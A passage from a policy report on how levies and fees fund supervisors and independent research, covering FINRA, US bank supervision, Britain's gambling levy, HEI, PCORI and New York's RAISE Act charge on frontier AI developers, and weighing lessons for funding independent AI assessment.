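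A shortage of money can't explain the drop, because FINRA was refunding fees in the same year that it cut its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700, largely through voluntary buyouts. FINRA chose how much supervision to do, and its members gained twice if that choice meant lower fees as well as fewer investigations. It is harder to say whether investors lost, since fewer cases could mean that brokers were behaving better.

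On this evidence, FINRA gives its members more say than an ordinary government agency would, and it has been slow to address problems that mainly hurt customers. The proof of capture is incomplete because nobody has compared FINRA with a similar regulator that brokers don't fund.

### The Alpine case

Alpine Securities, a small brokerage firm in Utah, had a different objection: a private body shouldn't hold this much power over a firm. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine's expulsion in 2022 for misusing customers' money and securities. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of continuing the same conduct and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled it at once. Alpine sued in 2023.

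In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine, a broker-dealer, until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. Expulsion would have ended Alpine's business, and it could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case. The court held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional, because a private body may help enforce federal law only under a government agency's supervision. The court didn't strike down FINRA, and it left Alpine's broader challenge to the lower court. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, so the ruling stands.

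The decision directly affects few firms, since FINRA expelled only one in 2025, and it does not change the fees. It matters more to anyone designing a new private body with compulsory membership. If expulsion from such a body would bar a firm from its line of business, a public agency probably has to be able to review the expulsion before it takes effect.

### Supervisors that banks can leave

*Who pays for banking supervision?* examined 90 supervisors and found that central banks were more likely to fund supervision with public money, while separate financial authorities were more likely to charge banks a levy. The United States uses both methods among banks that compete with each other.

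An American bank needs a charter, or legal permission to operate. A bank with a national charter pays an assessment to its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter pays a smaller assessment to the state and also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Neither of these federal supervisors charges the bank for supervision, because the FDIC pays for it from its insurance fund and the Federal Reserve pays for it from its own income.

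A bank can change supervisors by switching charters. Supporters say this protects banks from an overbearing or politically driven supervisor and lets them find one that suits their business. Critics expect agencies to compete for banks by being lenient. Both may be right, because a bank may have a good or bad reason for threatening to leave, and the agency would lose the same fee either way.

The pressure on the agency depends on two quantities:

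expected loss of income from a tough decision = (the firm's share of the agency's income) × (the increase in the chance that the firm leaves).

Suppose a tough rating raises the chance that a bank will leave by 20 percentage points. If the bank supplies one-thousandth of the agency's income, the expected loss is 0.02 per cent of income, which no manager would notice. If it supplies 13 per cent, the expected loss is 2.6 per cent, which could mean losing staff.

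### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

The second bank in that example resembles Washington Mutual, which was a thrift, a type of savings bank that mostly makes home loans. Thrifts had their own federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989 after a wave of thrift failures. The OTS relied on fees from the thrifts it supervised. Washington Mutual was by far the largest of them and supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of the agency's income from 2003 to 2008, according to the later Senate investigation.

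Large lenders could also move to the OTS. In 2007 Countrywide, then one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, so the OCC lost a major fee payer to the OTS.

Senate investigators counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS examiners had recorded at Washington Mutual over about five years, many of them concerning careless lending. The agency's managers mostly accepted the bank's promises to improve and took no formal action until 2008. The FDIC, which would have to compensate depositors if the bank failed, wanted a lower rating sooner, but the OTS resisted.

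Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. According to *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), the failure would have used up the whole deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not bought the bank's operations. The paper cites the Senate's conclusion that inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC had delayed corrective action.

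Washington Mutual's fees probably contributed to the OTS's leniency, but a single failure isn't enough to separate their effect from other causes. The OTS also believed in light supervision as a matter of policy, and other supervisors misjudged the housing market without having one dominant payer. The FDIC was strict with the bank, but that may have been more because it would have to cover the losses if the bank failed than because it didn't depend on the bank's fees.

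The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the OTS and, from July 2011, divided its work mainly between the OCC and the FDIC. This gave researchers a much larger group of banks to study. In *The death of a regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2022) found that supervision of the former OTS banks became stricter. Those banks then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 per cent, although one might expect strict supervision to discourage loans. Granja and Leuz suggest that tougher supervisors pushed the banks to correct weak management and poor lending practices, which left them better able to make loans that require careful judgement.

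This makes it less likely that Washington Mutual was an isolated lapse at the OTS. It also complicates the argument about fees, because many of the thrifts moved to the OCC, which also charges the banks it supervises, and still faced stricter treatment. Their new supervisor had a different culture, the financial crisis had changed the politics, and the thrifts were less important as payers. A thrift that had been a major source of income for the OTS was usually a minor one for the OCC, which also collected fees from the country's largest national banks.

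### Do banks that pay more get softer treatment?

Larger banks pay higher fees, but they also differ from small banks in their loans, their managers and the attention they receive. A direct test has to account for these differences, because thinner capital at larger banks might be unrelated to the fees.

Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, used jumps in fee schedules to test whether higher fees lead to softer supervision. Supervisors charge banks by size, but the charge doesn't rise smoothly. Two banks with $990 million and $1,010 million in assets have almost the same business, but if the schedule changes at $1 billion, one of them brings the supervisor noticeably more fee revenue than its size alone would suggest. If supervision also becomes softer at such points, and nothing else changes there, the fee is the most likely reason. Kisin and Manela concluded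 that banks that paid higher fees received more lenient supervision.

The design is better than simply comparing large and small banks, but other rules may take effect at the same size thresholds, and a bank near a threshold can adjust its growth to stay on the cheaper side. The result for banks near the thresholds also may not hold for one as large as Washington Mutual. The study was still a working paper three years later, when *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* cited it, so it deserves less weight than a result that other researchers have reproduced. Still, it suggests that fees can matter even when the payer is far too small to threaten an agency's survival.

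### Two examiners at the same bank

Agarwal and colleagues made an even closer comparison, between different supervisors examining the same bank. A 1994 law, the Riegle Act, let many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examinations so that they wouldn't face two in one year. The rotation was fixed at 12 or 18 months, so neither the bank nor the examiner could choose which supervisor examined a bank in trouble. The banks in the rotation made up about 80 per cent of American commercial banks by number and 38 per cent by assets.

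Each examination ends in a rating called CAMELS, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A worse rating can raise a bank's insurance premium and lead supervisors to order changes in how it operates.

Federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade the same bank. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that leaves the most room for judgement.

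Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks responded to the difference. Under federal supervisors, they reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. Some began to tidy up their accounts before a federal visit. That would inflate the federal examiners' ratings, so the true gap in strictness may be wider than the measured one.

A mixture of strict and lenient examiners isn't necessarily a mistake, but the researchers found two possible justifications hard to reconcile with the evidence. State examiners might do a quick check and leave the thorough one to federal examiners, or banks might confide more in a friendlier examiner. But state examiners doing only a first check wouldn't keep reversing federal examiners' conclusions. They also became even more lenient, relative to federal examiners, when the local economy was weak and careful supervision mattered most.

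States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones also had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government money from the 2008 rescue. When the FDIC sold failed banks in those states, it had to accept larger discounts on their assets. This evidence is weaker than the comparison within each bank because states differ in many ways. But a wider gap between the state and federal examiners also predicted trouble at individual banks.

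The study can't isolate the effect of fees. State agencies charged the banks for supervision and federal agencies didn't, but they also differed in their staff, budgets and local loyalties, and those were the explanations the researchers found evidence for. Local unemployment explained more of the state agencies' leniency than any other factor they examined. Even if taxpayers paid her salary, a state supervisor would know that closing a struggling bank might put her neighbours out of work. States that lacked money and skilled staff were also more lenient.

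The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. This doesn't rule out the problem elsewhere, since the KPMG leak at the PCAOB happened because inspectors wanted to work for the firm they inspected.

The study found that banks' choices about which state to enter or move to were related to how lenient that state's examiners were compared with federal ones. Banks apparently consider supervision when deciding where to operate, which gives a state that wants their business a reason to be lenient.

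### When fees soften supervision

Fee income looks most dangerous when an agency gets much of its money from a few firms and those firms can take it elsewhere. The OTS had both problems, and it was slow to act against Washington Mutual. Most of the banks in Kisin and Manela's study were much less important to their supervisors, so the risk probably rises with a firm's share of the agency's income. The ability to leave seems to matter more, since a large firm that can't leave has to keep paying and lobby for lighter treatment.

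Leaving FINRA is nearly impossible for a broker-dealer, so firms cannot punish an examiner by moving to a cheaper regulator. They can still influence supervision through board seats and through the pool of industry veterans from which FINRA's public governors often come. Critics have found slow reform and light discipline at FINRA, but not a case like Washington Mutual.

Spreading the cost over more firms would have made the OTS less dependent on Washington Mutual, but smaller thrifts could still have switched to another regulator. A single compulsory supervisor prevents switching but makes it more important who appoints the board. There are so few frontier AI developers that each would pay a large share of any levy. If a law let each developer choose among several approved intermediaries and sent its money to the one it chose, those intermediaries would be in the same position as the OTS,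 dependent on large payers that could leave.

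## How have levies worked when the money pays for research?

A drug company gets a decision from the FDA in return for its fee, and a broker needs FINRA's permission to trade. A company that pays for research about its own products gets nothing comparable, and the findings may give a regulator reason to restrict what it sells. Frontier developers would be in that position if they paid a levy to fund an access intermediary, because many outside researchers want to find faults in their models. The closest precedents are in gambling, air pollution and medicine, where companies have paid for research that could embarrass them.

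### Donations to GambleAware

Until 2025, Great Britain's Gambling Commission required each licensed operator to give money every year to at least one organisation working on the research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm, but it had no power to set the amount. According to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), many operators did not pay their fair share, and the four largest provided the vast majority of donations.

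The main recipient was GambleAware, a charity that received about £47 million from operators in 2022–23 and spent about £9 million of its income on research. Britain's public research councils had awarded only about £3 million for gambling research since 2019, so academics whom GambleAware turned down had few other places to apply. In Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025), John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, said it was hard to think of a gambling researcher who had never received money from GambleAware.

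Critics thought the donations had influenced which questions researchers asked. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told the magazine that the industry had always been comfortable with studies of what was wrong with individual gamblers, but less so with studies of advertising and addictive products. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, argued that research on "problem gamblers" and "responsible gambling" had framed the subject in a way that suited the industry.

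Although Prochaska and Cassidy had both wanted a compulsory levy for years, neither gave an example of an operator blocking a study or changing its results. The government also wrote only of a "perception" of inappropriate influence. But influence over which questions get studied, also a concern in drug research, is hard to document, because a researcher who expects a charity to dislike a proposal may never write it.

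Even if GambleAware never interfered with a study, its source of income probably kept some good researchers out of the field. McAlaney said he knew very good behavioural psychologists who would never do gambling research because of the risk to their reputations. The government also found that a small number of people, from a narrow range of disciplines, had produced most of the British work, and it didn't regard a shortage of research council money as the main obstacle.

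### The levy of April 2025

The Gambling Act 2005 allowed ministers to impose a levy, but they did not use the power until April 2025. Operators now pay a percentage of their previous year's gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus the winnings paid to them. The rates below come from the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*.

| Type of operator | Rate | Bill on a yield of £10 million |
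|---|---|---|
| Online gambling; gambling software | 1.1% | £110,000 |
| Casinos; betting shops | 0.5% | £50,000 |
| Bingo halls; adult arcades; on-course bookmakers | 0.2% | £20,000 |
| Family arcades; pool betting; gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% | £10,000 |

Charity lotteries pay 0.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out prizes and giving to good causes. The National Lottery, which is governed by a separate law, pays nothing.

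Online operators pay the most because the government links some online products to higher rates of problem gambling, and because betting shops and casinos cost more to run. Public health groups wanted a "polluter pays" levy without the discount for betting shops and casinos. The government replied that the causes of harmful gambling were too complex for a pure version of that principle.

New Zealand's gambling levy is tied more closely to measured harm than Britain's. The rate for each of four gambling sectors has to reflect how many people seek help because of that sector, as well as the approximate cost of the national programme against problem gambling. Setting rates this way requires data that Britain did not have. An AI levy would have the same difficulty, since nobody keeps a comparable count of people harmed by each developer's models.

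The British government had first proposed a separate category for the four largest operators. They would have kept paying the 1 per cent they had publicly promised, while everyone else moved up to full rates over three years. The four said this unfairly penalised them for having volunteered more in the past. The government dropped the category, partly because a merger or sale could change which firms belonged in it. A law that named today's frontier developers would go out of date in the same way.

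Ministers also dropped a plan to exempt operators with a yield below £500,000, after finding that it would have exempted about 80 per cent of licence holders. Only operators that would owe £10 or less are now exempt. An operator that fails to pay on time can lose its licence, according to Pound Sterling Live's *UK Gaming Economy Enters New Era as Operators Urged to Stay Agile*, which cites the Gambling Commission's guidance.

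Payers objected to some details more than to the principle. Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators* reports that the gambling industry's trade body said it had supported a mandatory levy, but that independent bookmakers had asked for a lower rate and got a higher one. The government had raised its proposed rates because they would have brought in only about £84 million a year, and it wanted between £90 million and £100 million.

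The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. The government had based its target on the cost of similar services in other areas of health, and it admitted that it lacked the evidence to calculate exactly how much gambling research, prevention and treatment needed. It is therefore unclear whether the surplus is useful or wasted. Unlike the PCAOB's fee, the levy doesn't start from an approved budget.

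### Who chooses the research

Half of the levy goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research. The research share of a £120 million levy is about £24 million, more than two and a half times what GambleAware spent on research in 2022–23. A small part of this goes to the Gambling Commission for its own studies, which have a budget of £2.8 million for 2026–27. The rest goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees the research councils.

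Ministers decide the split, and UKRI decides which studies to fund after peer review. A board drawn from four UK government departments and the Scottish and Welsh governments oversees the system. Operators asked for seats on the board and on a separate advisory group. Many other respondents wanted no industry members on the advisory group because they thought their presence would damage its credibility. The government's list of possible members included researchers, charities, regulators and people with experience of gambling harm, but no operators. The minister Ian Murray (2025) told Parliament that by December 2025 the group had become a working forum for officials and the bodies that spend the money.

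Operators therefore have no formal say over individual grants. The research share has less protection, because the regulations that created the levy don't specify how ministers should divide the money. The culture secretary and the Treasury approve the allocation, so a government that disliked the findings could shift money from research to treatment without repealing anything. The government has promised a formal review by 2030, which will cover the split.

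As of August 2026, UKRI had a budget of £20 million to £25 million a year for five years. It had funded an evidence centre, 19 partnerships between universities and other organisations, and more than 30 quick reviews of existing research. It had also placed researchers in government departments, including one to work on gambling advertising. The University of Glasgow's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* lists King's College London, Sheffield and Swansea as partners in the centre, which Glasgow leads.

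The partnerships begin with small awards. The University of St Andrews' *Funding awarded for new national research programme on gambling harms* describes a one-year grant of £150,000, during which the team will prepare a bid for a four-year project worth £5 million. Starting with a small award limits how much UKRI can lose on a weak proposal in a field with few experienced researchers. A new AI access fund would probably face the same shortage of experienced researchers.

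Some of the funded research could embarrass the gambling companies that pay for it. London South Bank University's *New funding for gambling harm programme built on lived experience and evidence* (2026) reports an award to develop and evaluate lessons that challenge the industry's "gamble responsibly" message. The university's partner is the charity Gambling with Lives. Bristol researchers received money to map the evidence on how commercial practices contribute to harm, and a Swansea team reviewed restrictions on marketing. Other projects study individuals, with topics such as sleep and relapse, so UKRI has not replaced one narrow agenda with another.

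### Complaints from campaigners and from the industry

The programme's first big call for proposals, published in June 2025, offered up to £10 million for the evidence centre. It described partnerships outside universities as essential and named "industry" among the possible partners, which campaigners read as an invitation to gambling companies. UKRI replied that it had meant businesses of any kind, and it revised the details of the call seven times in under two months. Prochaska said the themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry".

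UKRI's final rules, set out in its call for the centre, bar operators that owe the levy from hosting or receiving grants and restrict what they can contribute to a project. UKRI also doesn't expect a researcher to hold operators' money and a programme grant at the same time. An operator may still provide something a study needs, such as its own data, but only for a limited time and purpose. UKRI must approve the arrangement in advance, the researchers must disclose it, and the operator cannot pay for the study or appear as a co-author.

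Researchers whom GambleAware had funded were a harder problem. Some academics wanted UKRI to exclude them for at least three years, and Cassidy said that five years was generally good practice in fields where industry profits had paid for research into harm. McAlaney objected that this would stop nearly every established scholar from working. UKRI decided to examine conflicts of interest case by case. This was probably right for a field with so few specialists, though it means that some of the people who produced the earlier research will help judge what is missing from it. A strict ban in AI safety would be just as disruptive, because many of the field's researchers have received credits, grants or salaries from developers.

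By the summer of 2026 the loudest complaints came from the betting industry's side. In Racing Post's *Get ready for a tidal wave of junk science*, Dan Waugh, a partner in a consultancy that advises the betting sector, wrote that the industry feared the Glasgow centre would become a "propaganda machine for prohibition". He pointed out that its head, Heather Wardle, had chaired a medical commission on gambling and had called for restrictions on betting. He also argued that UKRI in effect blacklists researchers who work with operators but not those who campaign against them.

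Waugh has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. Wardle's policy views don't show that her centre will produce bad research, since an expert who has studied a product for years may well conclude that the law should restrict it. Waugh's point about unequal rules is better. Industry money is easier to define and ban than a strong belief about the industry, but both can affect what a researcher looks for. An intermediary for AI research would need applicants to disclose campaigning roles as well as payments, and reviewers who disagree about how dangerous the models are.

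Both complaints concern what researchers might find, and it is too early to check them against published results. Murray (2026) wrote in *Gambling* in March that the first annual report on how the levy was spent should appear that summer.

The change of system also left some charities short of money. Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* describes three-month grants from April 2026 for groups that had relied on operators' donations but failed to win levy money. For prevention work in England, the UK government's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* set aside a provisional £25.4 million for 33 organisations. Applicants had to review any materials and methods they had adopted while funded by operators or GambleAware. If developers ended their research credits once a levy began, academics who depend on those credits could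 face a similar funding gap.

The levy also does not make operators share data. In 2024 the government planned for UKRI to "encourage" sharing, but applicants still need a company's agreement to use its records. A researcher can therefore be fully funded, after selection by independent reviewers, and still be unable to study how an operator identifies its most profitable customers. Researchers who want to study closed AI models face the same obstacle.

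### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American research body, handled both funding and confidential data without a levy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulated vehicle emissions, set it up with the motor industry in 1980 to study the health effects of those emissions. Neither side trusted research that the other had paid for, so they agreed to split the core cost equally and leave the science to people who worked for neither of them. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

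Sponsors can suggest subjects when HEI writes its long-term plan, but they do not choose the studies. A research committee of independent scientists invites proposals and selects the teams. A second committee, which had no part in selecting the study, reviews the finished work and writes a commentary. HEI publishes the study and the commentary together whether or not the results suit its sponsors, and it doesn't recommend policies.

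The second committee matters because people who chose a study may be reluctant to admit that it went wrong. The split also makes it harder for a sponsor to suppress an unwelcome result, because the sponsor would have to influence two groups of scientists and then prevent publication.

HEI's best-known work began with a dispute over other people's research. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, the researchers found that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26 per cent higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest. A larger study using American Cancer Society records also linked fine particles to earlier deaths. In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles, and complying with those limits was likely to be expensive for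 industry.

Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused to publish them because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Instead, it asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. HEI appointed a panel of experts to oversee the work, which a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa carried out. The original researchers gave this team access to their data.

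Krewski's team first checked the data against the original records, found only minor errors, and repeated the calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and added factors that the first researchers had left out, to see whether the link disappeared. In 2000 it reported that the death rate was 28 per cent higher in the dirtiest of the six cities than in the cleanest, almost the same as Harvard's 26 per cent. It also found that the link was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths in the Cancer Society data. These findings raised some new questions about the cause.

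Both the EPA and the industry largely accepted the finding that the original calculations were sound. They had jointly paid for the body that organised the check, but neither had picked the team, which had seen the confidential records. The same calculations could have convinced far fewer people if an EPA contractor or a consultant to the car makers had done them.

Acceptance of the calculations didn't settle how strict the limits should be, and it didn't last in Congress. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from the same studies, and in 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its own use of research whose data were not public. A trusted intermediary can settle whether a result is correct, but people who dislike the regulation based on it will still look for reasons to reject the result.

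In this case HEI acted much as an AI access intermediary would. It found qualified outsiders, got them access to records that the owner could not release, and published what they found. But Harvard wanted the reanalysis because it expected to be proved right, while a developer that suspects its model has a serious fault may prefer to refuse access.

HEI's sponsors have also kept funding it when its results favoured one of them over the other. In 2015 it published a study in which rats breathed exhaust from modern diesel engines for most of their lives without developing more lung tumours, a result that favoured engine makers. Each sponsor can expect some favourable results over a long enough period. A fund that looked only for dangerous abilities in AI models would give developers less reason to keep contributing voluntarily.

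### A small fee on every health plan

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American non-profit, funds studies that compare medical treatments, such as surgery and physiotherapy for the same back problem. Congress created it in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and pays for it partly through a yearly fee on health insurers and on employers that insure their own staff. For plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, the fee is $3.84 per person covered, so a plan with 10,000 members owes $38,400.

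The rate rises with national health spending. The payments bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Congress adds money from general taxation. Most of the total goes to PCORI and about a fifth to the federal health department.

PCORI's board approves the studies after scientists, patients and others have reviewed the proposals. The head of GAO appoints most of the board. The law reserves places for patients, doctors, insurers, and drug and device makers, so industry has seats on the board but can't hold all of them.

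The fee has caused less trouble than the gambling levy, perhaps because the research rarely reflects badly on those who pay it. If PCORI finds that an expensive drug works no better than a cheap one, the manufacturer loses sales and the insurer saves money. Drug and device makers had more to fear, and Congress limited the research in ways that protected them. For example, it barred PCORI from using a threshold based on cost per year of healthy life to decide which treatments are worth having. A company that can't influence a research body's grants may still persuade legislators to stop that body from studying a subject.

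### Who sets the sum, chooses the studies and can stop the money

| | Who sets the sum | Who chooses the studies | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GambleAware, before 2025 | Each operator | GambleAware | Any operator could cut its donation |
| British gambling levy | Ministers, through rates that Parliament approves | UKRI, and the Gambling Commission for a small part | Ministers and Parliament |
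| HEI | The EPA and the motor industry | A committee of independent scientists | Either sponsor |
| PCORI | Congress, by a formula in law | PCORI's board | Congress |

Operators no longer control the sum, which is the levy's clearest improvement on the donations. An operator that objects to the Glasgow centre can write to newspapers and lobby ministers, but it can't reduce its payment. Lobbying could still succeed, and even a small, widely spread charge can disappear when it expires. Congress let the PCORI fee lapse in 2019, then restored it that December for ten years.

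HEI's funding looks less secure, because no law requires car makers to contribute and the EPA's half depends on federal budgets. It has lasted since 1980 partly because each sponsor needs the other. If the car makers left, the EPA could fund its own research, and they would lose a source of evidence that the agency finds hard to dismiss. They also need the EPA to stay, because without it their studies would look like any other company research. Frontier developers would have a similar reason to stay in a joint fund only if regulators relied on its results.

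HEI's separation of roles doesn't depend on how it is funded, so a body funded by a levy could adopt it. One committee would choose the research, another would review it, and publication would not need anyone's consent. UKRI independently selects the research funded by the gambling levy, but ministers still control how much of the levy goes to research. Parliament could limit that control by writing the research share into the regulations, but the share would then be harder to correct if 20 per cent turned out to be too much or too little.

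## What levies and pooled funds exist or are proposed for frontier AI?

New York has passed a law that requires frontier AI developers to fund the state office that supervises them. This charge is closer to the fees that banks pay their supervisors than to Britain's gambling levy, which also funds research. Two other plans would pool developers' money to pay independent testers, one through voluntary contributions and the other under a federal law.

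### New York's assessment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires frontier developers to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a revised version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

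The revised version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges only "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Under section 1428, such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the charge.

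The state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will set the charge. It must bill the large developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. As with the PCAOB's fee, the department's costs determine the total, which the payers share. "Pro rata" means "in proportion", but section 1428 has no formula for calculating each company's share.

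The best available guide to the total is the state budget, which sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If five developers split that sum equally, each would owe about $2.1 million. If the department divided it by revenue, a company with half the group's revenue would owe $5.2 million. An equal split would be hardest on a company that had only just passed the $500 million threshold, but even that company would owe only about 0.4 per cent of its revenue, which is modest.

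The department has long charged the firms it regulates. Harris, then its superintendent, told legislators in her budget testimony for fiscal year 2024 that it oversaw about 3,000 financial institutions, whose assessments covered its operating expenses. It bills licensed virtual-currency firms quarterly based on estimated costs, then corrects the total once it knows what it spent.

If the department used the same method for AI developers and expected to spend $10.4 million, a developer with a quarter of the total would pay four instalments of $650,000. If the actual cost was $12 million, the developer's share would be $3 million, and it would owe another $400,000 at the end of the year. This protects the department from a shortfall, but developers would carry the risk of overspending, so they would have good reason to ask for a published budget.

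The budget line also suggests that the charge won't free the office from yearly budget politics. The legislature probably authorises the spending first, and the department then recovers it from developers. If so, a governor or legislature that wanted lighter supervision could cut the office's budget, which would also lower developers' bills. Those who pay the PCAOB's fees benefited in the same way when the SEC approved a smaller budget for 2026.

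### Who has to pay, and what happens if they don't

Under the act, smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but they owe no share of the cost of supervision. The large developers therefore pay for the whole group. This spares young companies a bill they might struggle to pay, and there are unlikely to be enough of them to add much to the total.

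As written, the penalties for not paying are weak. A company that fails to file its disclosure statement, or to correct false information in it, can owe $1,000 a day. For a missed payment, the office can impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which might double the bill or only recover the original debt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these larger penalties cover matters such as missing documents and misleading statements.

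The ban on operating in New York is a much stronger threat, since a developer would lose access to the state's customers. It isn't yet clear how the state would enforce it. When New York opened its registration website in November 2026, a spokesperson wouldn't explain how the state would act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York can't revoke a developer's licence, as Britain can when a gambling operator doesn't pay its levy, because developers only register.

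Unlike the thrifts, developers also have no rival supervisor in the state to turn to. A developer could escape the charge only by keeping its models out of New York, not by moving its headquarters. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the act can cover a company based elsewhere if its models operate even partly in the state.

### What the money buys

State senator Andrew Gounardes and state assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the act. The New York State Senate's announcement of its signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) as a new office within the department, "funded by fees on developers themselves".

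In September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that existing department staff were already working on the act and that more people would join DIGIT in the following months.

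DIGIT mostly receives and reviews information. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has occurred. Large developers must also send DIGIT regular summaries, normally every quarter, of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. DIGIT can write further rules, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report on incidents and its recommended changes to the act.

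Developers will be paying for DIGIT to collect information about their models, but independent researchers will be able to use little of it. The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly report must combine and anonymise the incidents. DIGIT may pass the originals to other government bodies. There are sound reasons for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could teach others to repeat it.

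The act also does not require developers to let researchers examine their models. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that allowed very little outside testing could meet the second requirement by accurately reporting that.

The definition of deployment excludes giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation, so a developer can share an unreleased model with a testing group without first publishing the report that a release requires. This removes a possible excuse for refusing access, but it does not give the testing group a right to access.

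### A research centre with no share of the levy

Separately, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on 10 November 2026 at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). More than 80 researchers from across the state will test frontier systems and conduct basic research there, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University.

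The centre was backed by $55 million in donations and capital when the state first announced it in January 2026, The Paypers reports. That is more than five times the budget line for the RAISE Act, but gifts and capital grants are usually one-off payments, whereas DIGIT has a legal right to bill developers every year. If the centre has to find new donors in five years, its funding will be less secure than DIGIT's.

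The centre will use the computers of Empire AI, a university consortium. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) puts Empire AI's financing at about $340 million in public funding and $160 million from private investors. These computers will be valuable for studying models whose weights anyone can download, but much less so for closed ones.

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. This may slightly understate its access, since researchers can also send prompts to any model on sale. But the centre would need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model or look inside a closed one. Its researchers are therefore in much the same position as other academics, although developers may find it harder to refuse an invitation from a state-backed centre.

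The centre will also help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that developers submit. If DIGIT paid the centre for these reviews, it could reasonably count the expense as a cost of administering the act and pass it on to developers through the levy. It would be much harder to pass on the cost of an experiment on a model's internals, because the act does not require anyone to run one.

### A voluntary fund for independent testers

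*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) contains the proposal closest to a central pool. Santeri Koivula, a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, wrote it with Alejandro Tlaie, a fellow at the AI safety organisation SaferAI who also worked on Charnock and colleagues' study of access.

Koivula and Tlaie start from the premise that assessors are often small and may depend heavily on one AI company. They add that some of an assessor's staff may still hold shares in a developer they used to work for, because former employees often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving, and that others may hope for a job there. Philanthropic grants have helped to pay for independent work, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too small and unpredictable to support a whole field.

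Under their plan, each leading company would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI:

contribution = 0.0005 × capital spending on general-purpose AI.

Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, which would mean contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million each. They compare these sums with the audit fees of large American companies. Five such companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million in total, far more than the $10 million or so that the AI Safety Fund's backers first pledged. Contributions would rise automatically with capital spending, so a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

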